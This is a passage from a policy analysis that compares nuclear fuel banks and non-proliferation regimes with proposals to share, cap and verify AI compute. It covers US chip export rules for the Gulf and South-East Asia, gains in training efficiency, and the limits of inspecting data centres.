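or about four years, to reach the ceiling. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same cluster nearly 2,000 years. The draft lets members answer a breach with sanctions and, in extreme cases, with sabotage or force.

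The plan's rules apply to leading countries as well as latecomers, so it avoids the complaint about two classes of members that weakened Bush's 2004 proposal. The paper acknowledges that governments will not adopt the plan soon and describes a staged route towards it.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), does include a promise by members to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute AI's potential benefits globally (Article VII). Many states without nuclear weapons are already disappointed with the comparable promise in Article IV of the NPT, so a vague promise about AI would probably persuade few of them.

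*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies mainly on threats. It predicts that rival powers will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. It also recommends that governments track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile states. Under this mix of export limits and deterrence, the main reward for restraint is avoiding sabotage.

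| Proposal | Who supplies whom | What the recipient gives up | Who checks | On a breach | Nearest nuclear scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips for Peace* | United States and allies supply members | Unregulated frontier AI | International body, other members, intelligence agencies | Expulsion, loss of chips and software | Export limit |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Chip exporters supply certified countries | Unregulated frontier AI | International AI Agency | Loss of chip imports | Export limit |
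| MAGIC | One laboratory supplies its members | All other advanced AI development | Left open | Left open | Jointly owned plant and renunciation |
| Bridge-power partnership | Members supply themselves | Nothing | No restraint to check | No restraint to breach | Jointly owned plant |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Nobody | Training above the ceiling | Members, through the monitoring of chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Renunciation by all |
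| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chip exporters supply trusted buyers | A bid for dominance | Rival powers | Sabotage | Export limit |

### No equivalent of the fuel bank

O'Keefe and Belfield both take the NPT as a model, but nobody appears to have developed a detailed plan for an international compute reserve like the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The closest ideas from 2026 concern sharing compute and securing its supply. The World Economic Forum (2026) discusses pooled regional capacity and "digital embassies", which let a country store data and run software abroad under agreed legal protections, as Estonia does in Luxembourg. The safeguards in these plans protect a country's control over its data but do not limit the AI it develops.

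*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to "pull ahead" in AI infrastructure. The coalition it proposes is meant to win a competition, a very different purpose from a fuel bank's.

CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute on national security, comes closer to the reasoning behind fuel banks. It advises the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications, partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". A government that can buy good AI services would have less reason to build its own frontier data centres. As with fuel banks, this would do little to dissuade a government that wants the capability for security or prestige. The recipient would make no promise in return, so it could accept the applications and build the data centres anyway.

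### American chips in the Gulf

The United States has much more experience attaching conditions to chip exports than offering chips in return for restraint. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, would have remained unable to buy the chips, and most countries fell between the two. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and negotiated with individual governments instead.

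The US government reached an agreement with the UAE that month. The two governments planned an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, as much as five large reactors produce. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is developing the first gigawatt with American partners. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

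G42 had by then given up some of its Chinese connections under American pressure, agreeing to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. G42 made a real concession by giving up a rival to its American suppliers, but it kept its freedom to develop AI. The later export authorisations added requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of chips to forbidden users. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that some UAE companies built special compliance systems to meet these requirements.

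In July 2026 the United States loosened its terms for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the buyers that may now receive advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027. To keep this status they must by then either "become U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval.
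- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, and the approvals do not override separate bans on certain users and uses. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. If G42 moved its headquarters or ownership to the United States, the US government would have more legal control over it. Urenco's founders, by contrast, wanted no single country to control their company.

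The published rule does not limit the size or abilities of the AI models these buyers may train, and it sets no condition on Chinese equipment. So the UAE received licence-free chips without making a promise about AI comparable to its nuclear renunciation. The military terms are also looser than those in nuclear trade. A 123 agreement forbids the partner to use American supplies for any military purpose, while the chip rule names the UAE's armed forces as an approved buyer.

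The reasons for the change had little to do with AI safety. The Federal Register notice cites the UAE's help to the United States in the 2026 war against Iran, its investment of more than $1 trillion in the American economy and its controls on its own exports. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the chips as a reward for that help. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) adds that the change creates revenue for American technology companies.

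Saudi Arabia has not received the same treatment, so its buyers still need licences. The Saudi company Humain nonetheless said in November 2025 that it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and in October 2026 it announced a project with about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts of capacity. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), so the number of chips in the country overstates what Saudi developers can use.

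Both Gulf arrangements are export limits with lists or licences for trusted buyers. A data centre that an American company owns and runs in Abu Dhabi is closer to a black-box enrichment plant, because the host gains jobs and services while the owner controls the machines. CNAS wanted safeguards to ensure that neither country could overtake the United States in compute. Those safeguards would restrain the Gulf states relative to the United States and leave frontier AI development under American control.

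The terms could tighten again. Hancock reports that members of Congress want to add several bills on chip controls to the annual defence act. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote *The Compute Coalition*, expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to who uses the chips, after the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

### Limits on whom a data centre may serve

In November 2026 the United States also began to regulate how foreign data centres use American chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that takes on such customers later also needs a licence,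 and operators already serving them have 90 days to obtain one. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, these chips would reach the 10²⁴ operations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft in about a month, but would need more than 40 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. A Chinese company would therefore have to combine many data centres, each below the threshold, to train a frontier model. The rule counts networked data centres together to prevent that.

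Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict their imports, require new licences or downgrade their export status. This is the clearest case of a government making access to compute depend on how a foreign country's data centres use it. But the condition protects an American lead over China, and a Malaysian company that obtained a licence could still train a frontier model of its own.

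Malaysia is one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for which the rule newly requires licences because of the risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if certain reports are made to the department. By 26 November Nvidia had stopped shipping chips to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). The designers of the fuel banks planned for this sort of political interruption, though they expected to help customers with clean records. A local company that has never resold a chip can now lose its supply because others in the region did, and it has no reserve to draw on.

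In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse certain chip exports to China, and introduced case-by-case review. Other governments may be less willing to accept limits on AI in return for chips if China can buy some without doing so.

### Public computing without restraint

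Many governments would prefer computing capacity that no foreign supplier can switch off. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) describes a growing desire in Europe for domestic data centres. It also warns that the United States is developing the legal means to cut off access. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology.

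The European Union plans to build "gigafactories", large computing centres financed with public and private money. European companies and researchers would use them to develop advanced AI, so the programme resembles a jointly owned enrichment plant whose members want the capability for themselves. It does not require participants to give up anything in return. It would also leave Europe dependent on American chips unless European companies learned to make competitive ones.

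Plans for poorer countries are less definite. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* records a panel that considered an alliance modelled on GAVI, which finances vaccines for low-income countries. At the UN in September 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits of AI. Neither idea makes help conditional on restraint. If either came to supply compute from a common stock, it would resemble a fuel bank that customers could draw on at any time.

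Some recipients would resist stricter terms. Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Developing countries raised a similar objection to the fuel banks. These countries can also turn to China, which launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatories (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). O'Keefe had warned that any American offer might have to compete with Chinese technology with fewer conditions, as American reactors already compete with Russian ones.

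Governments do not yet agree even on where to negotiate. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

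## How uranium enrichment and AI computing differ

A fuel bank can work because enriched uranium leaves the plant that made it. The customer receives fuel that keeps its reactor running for years, but learns nothing about centrifuges. Once the fuel has arrived, the supplier cannot quickly stop the reactor, and the customer still cannot make more fuel. Shared computing power cannot play the same role because no form of it quite gives the recipient a secure supply without the means of production.

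Many authors have nonetheless drawn lessons for AI from nuclear history, and Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and owes much of its progress to private organisations. Hatz answers that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

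### What corresponds to reactor fuel

A chip used to train AI is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, and treats chips as the scarce input that governments could regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also uses the comparison, but notes that chips carry out the process and data is the material processed.

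In this analogy, a data centre is the enrichment plant, algorithms and engineers' experience are the know-how, and the trained model, a file of weights, is the product. The model needs chips to run, much as fuel needs a reactor, but it can run on the same chips that trained it. A power reactor cannot enrich uranium (though it does make plutonium), whereas a country with enough chips to run AI services for its whole population may well have enough to train its own model.

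| What the supplier provides | What the recipient can do | What it keeps after a cut-off | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a finished model | Use the model within the supplier's rules | Whatever the model has already produced | Electricity imported by cable |
| Rented computing time | Train and run its own models in the supplier's data centre | Any weights it has copied out | Machine time in someone else's enrichment plant |
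| Model weights | Run and modify the model on its own chips | The model, permanently | Fuel that never burns up |
| Chips | Train and run anything | The chips, for as long as they work | Centrifuges |

With hosted access, the supplier can refuse particular uses and end the service within seconds. The customer can still copy some of the capability by training a smaller model on the hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation.

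Customers keep more from rented computing time than from enrichment services. An enrichment company decides how far to enrich a customer's uranium, but the owner of a data centre usually does not look at what a customer is training. Because the customer can download the finished model, cutting off its access prevents it from training the next model but does not affect the last one.

Like low-enriched uranium, a finished model's weights give their owner a head start on making something more dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty accounts for this with a lower limit on further training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*, it caps the further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations, a tenth of its cap for training a new one.

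A supplier that delivers chips keeps the least control. It can refuse to sell newer ones, but the recipient already has the plant.

### The same model on fewer chips

Suppose that training a model takes 10²⁶ operations, and that a country has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. If the training run uses 40 percent of that speed, it takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

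or about 290 days. At the 2025 price used earlier, the chips would cost roughly $310 million.

The number of operations does not stay at 10²⁶, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then looked at families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, to see how much capability extra compute buys by itself. They attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. In their model

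$$C = k\ln F + b$$

*C* is capability, *F* is the number of training operations and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimated value of *k* is about 0.168, and *b* is estimated to rise by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

After two years at that rate, training the same model takes a thirty-sixth of the compute. The country could train it in about 8 days on its 10,000 chips, or in 290 days on fewer than 300 chips.

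| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time on 10,000 chips, two years later | Chips needed for a 290-day run, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 days | 10,000 |
| 2 times | 72 days | 2,500 |
| 6 times | 8 days | 278 |
| 50 times | 3 hours | 4 |

The table's range, from no gain to a 50-fold gain, comes from the estimates of Ho and colleagues. They had only three usable model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and *k* varied considerably among them. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured only about an 8-fold gain in very small models but estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold at large scale, most of it from one design change, the switch to the transformer. If that pattern holds, a small hidden cluster would benefit less than average, and progress would come in jumps.

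The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range, 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. These rates may now be too low. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Enriching the uranium for a bomb takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU) today and will take the same in ten years. Better centrifuges lower the cost of that work but not the amount. Training a given AI model, by contrast, takes less computing each year. If enrichment improved as fast, a bomb would need only about 130 SWU two years from now. The 2015 deal with Iran could set a limit on centrifuges and leave it unchanged for a decade, whereas a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about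 1,700 after one year and under 300 after two to keep the same model out of reach.

Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing and AI progress, estimates that the first model to exceed that figure was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. So some of the best models of 2026 took less compute to train than a model released the year before.

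The figure caused some alarm among people who work on treaties. backslashN (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that it was bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous, or might be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Fable, Anthropic's strongest released line, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. Even if that guess is right, it would be reassuring only briefly, because another year at the sixfold rate would bring the requirement below 2 × 10²⁵.

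A final training run is also only a small part of what a frontier company computes. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, and estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the operating supply at the end of 2025, though that includes serving its customers. Using a known training method takes far less compute than discovering it. A country with 10,000 chips would therefore depend on algorithms that others had found, and these spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. Abdul Qadeer Khan needed years and a network of suppliers to turn stolen designs into working centrifuges, but someone with the right chips could try a stolen training method the same week.

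### Copying a model and producing uranium

A supplier that gives away a tonne of LEU has one tonne less, and a thief can take only what they can carry. But copying a model's weights doesn't use up the original, so one leak, or one developer that chooses to publish the weights, can supply everybody.

Developers of open-weight models do that, and they are not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its own capability index.

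The lag is longer for hacking, one of the abilities governments worry about most. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates the lag at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put an earlier version 4 to 7 months behind, and had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for older open-weight models. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI, stressed that the earlier version was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

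A supplier of hosted access can withhold only a few months of progress as long as somebody keeps publishing models. A fuel bank would be in the same position if another country gave LEU to anyone who wanted it, without safeguards. Any bargain that relies on withholding models has to include the developers that publish them, or pay those developers to stop.

The number of chips a country has still limits how many copies of a free model it can run at once. A government that wanted a million AI agents working on a problem would need a great many chips. Control of compute therefore restricts the scale of use for longer than it restricts access to the model.

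### Stored fuel and daily service

A reactor owner can cheaply store a spare year's fuel, but computing time cannot be stored. A ministry that relies on a hosted model loses access as soon as the supplier closes its account. This gives the supplier much more leverage than any uranium exporter has, so a cautious government would hesitate to accept the arrangement.

A bank of spare AI chips would become outdated. The LEU that the IAEA received in 2019 is as useful as it was then, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that growth continued, a reserve with 1 percent of the computing power sold in one quarter would have about 0.01 percent of the computing power sold in a quarter five years later. More efficient algorithms would partly make up for this by letting old chips do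 more, but the owner of the reserve would still fall behind.

A closer equivalent of the fuel bank would be a neutral body that holds a copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run the model. It would release the copy to a customer whose supplier had cut off service for political reasons. Storing the weights would cost almost nothing, but nobody could take them back once they were released, and a break-in would be far more serious than the loss of a few cylinders of uranium from the fuel bank in Kazakhstan.

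Open-weight models already give countries most of the protection against losing access that a bank would provide. On Raschka's measure, a country that lost access to hosted models on 3 December could have downloaded a model about as good as the best proprietary one from early September. The country would need its own chips to run the model, and it would have made no promises in return for it.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

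Inspectors at an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium cylinders and swab surfaces for particles that show how far the operators have enriched the uranium. They could not tell from examining an AI chip whether it had trained a forbidden model.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

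The 10,000-chip run described above is therefore about as small as satellites can reliably detect today. After one year of sixfold gains, the same run would need about 1,700 chips, probably too few for satellites to detect. Centrifuge plants have been that hard to find for decades, so AI computing is easier to detect for now, but perhaps only for a year or two.

Ownership records help somewhat. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Some chips have certainly been diverted. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If smuggling explains the difference, it would amount to about 100,000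 H100s at the price used above, ten times as many as in the example cluster.

After inspectors find a data centre, they have to establish what its chips are doing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing. Software can recognise AI training from such records with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds checks such as auditing how much capacity a cloud company provides to each customer, but these would detect violations without preventing them.

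Other methods are further off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator could later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints, without having revealed the data at the time. Meters on the chips would be more direct. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's software could tamper with them. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including secure meters and cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained, are the least mature. They would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

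That is five and a half years at best. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the 10,000-chip run would by then need about 220 chips. At the sixfold rate it would need a single chip for about five months, but that figure is hardly credible, mostly because it extrapolates the rate too far.

An agreement could try to slow the gains in efficiency by restricting research on algorithms, whereas the IAEA has never had to police theoretical research in physics. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover research on algorithms, and lists 28 ways of checking compliance, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code. Some of these methods are not ready, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable.

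Negotiators could also limit the product instead of the effort, as a limit on enrichment level does for uranium. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Such a limit would not need tightening whenever algorithms improved. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect later training, when models learn to solve problems and write code. An inspector would also need access to the raw model, one of a company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates its compute, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Both steps are useful, but they depend on the company's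 consent.

Hosted access avoids most of these difficulties because the supplier runs the machines and can see what each customer does, but the customer has to accept monitoring by a foreign company.

### Who can make the machines

Chip-making is where compute has its greatest advantage over uranium as a target for control. Many industrial countries could build centrifuges, whereas advanced AI chips depend on a few companies at almost every step. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that governments could halt all production if they had to.

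Export limits should therefore delay a newcomer much longer for chips than they did for centrifuges. But they don't affect the 20 million chips already in use, and the minimum useful number of chips keeps falling. Ansari also warns that the concentration of chip production may fade in roughly the time it would take to develop secure meters, so governments could lose control of the factories just as the meters became ready.

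### What a country would give up

A plant that enriches uranium for one large reactor produces about $25 million worth of enrichment a year at the 2026 spot price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue is more than $65 billion, about 2,600 times the value of the plant's output. Few countries could create such a company, but even a 1 percent chance of one would be worth $650 million a year in expected revenue.

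A government that renounces frontier AI gives up a possible industry and some of its future military strength, whereas renouncing a small, unprofitable enrichment plant means losing only prestige and the option of building a bomb. A ban on uranium enriched to 90 percent does not harm the electricity industry, but a ban on AI models that help attackers might also remove the best models for drug research or programming.

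Countries might give up less by not developing frontier AI if cheap models became good enough. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A country could then get much of the economic benefit without a frontier developer of its own, though the same models would make a supplier's offer of access less attractive.

### Why shared compute might do better than a fuel bank

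People in a country offered access to the best AI models would use them, and that access could be worth far more to the country than fuel insurance. A supplier could also withdraw it from a government that broke its promise. The offer would therefore matter to governments that would never change their plans in return for fuel insurance.

The offer would also stay attractive because AI models improve every year, whereas LEU delivered in 2030 will be no better than LEU delivered in 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with sixfold annual gains in efficiency, that would give the leaders about 30 times as much effective compute after one year and 900 times after two. A country that left the arrangement with 10,000 chips could soon reproduce today's best model, but it would be far behind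 the best model of that time. Few governments would want to fall that far behind, and the supplier would not need inspectors to make this happen.

This argument is strongest for hosted access and for dangers that come from having the most advanced AI, such as a decisive military advantage. It also depends on suppliers acting together, because a government that can switch to a rival supplier's models loses less by leaving.

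### Why it might do worse

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it were far behind the leading models. To guard against such dangers, an agreement has to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach, but that level costs less to attain every year. A state that gave up enrichment in 2009 and has no plant would still have to build one before it could enrich enough uranium for a bomb. But if a state gave up frontier training in 2026 and kept a few thousand chips for its hospitals and universities, it might be able to train a 2026 frontier model by 2028 without buying another chip.

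Recipients would also have good reason to ask for more than hosted access. After Nvidia halted shipments in South-East Asia, a cautious government would want model weights or chips in its own country. These forms of sharing leave it with the most capability if the agreement fails.

A fuel bank that fails does little harm, because unused uranium in Kazakhstan brings nobody closer to a bomb. If a chip-sharing scheme collapsed, however, every former member would still have a data centre, which would become more capable each year as algorithms improved.
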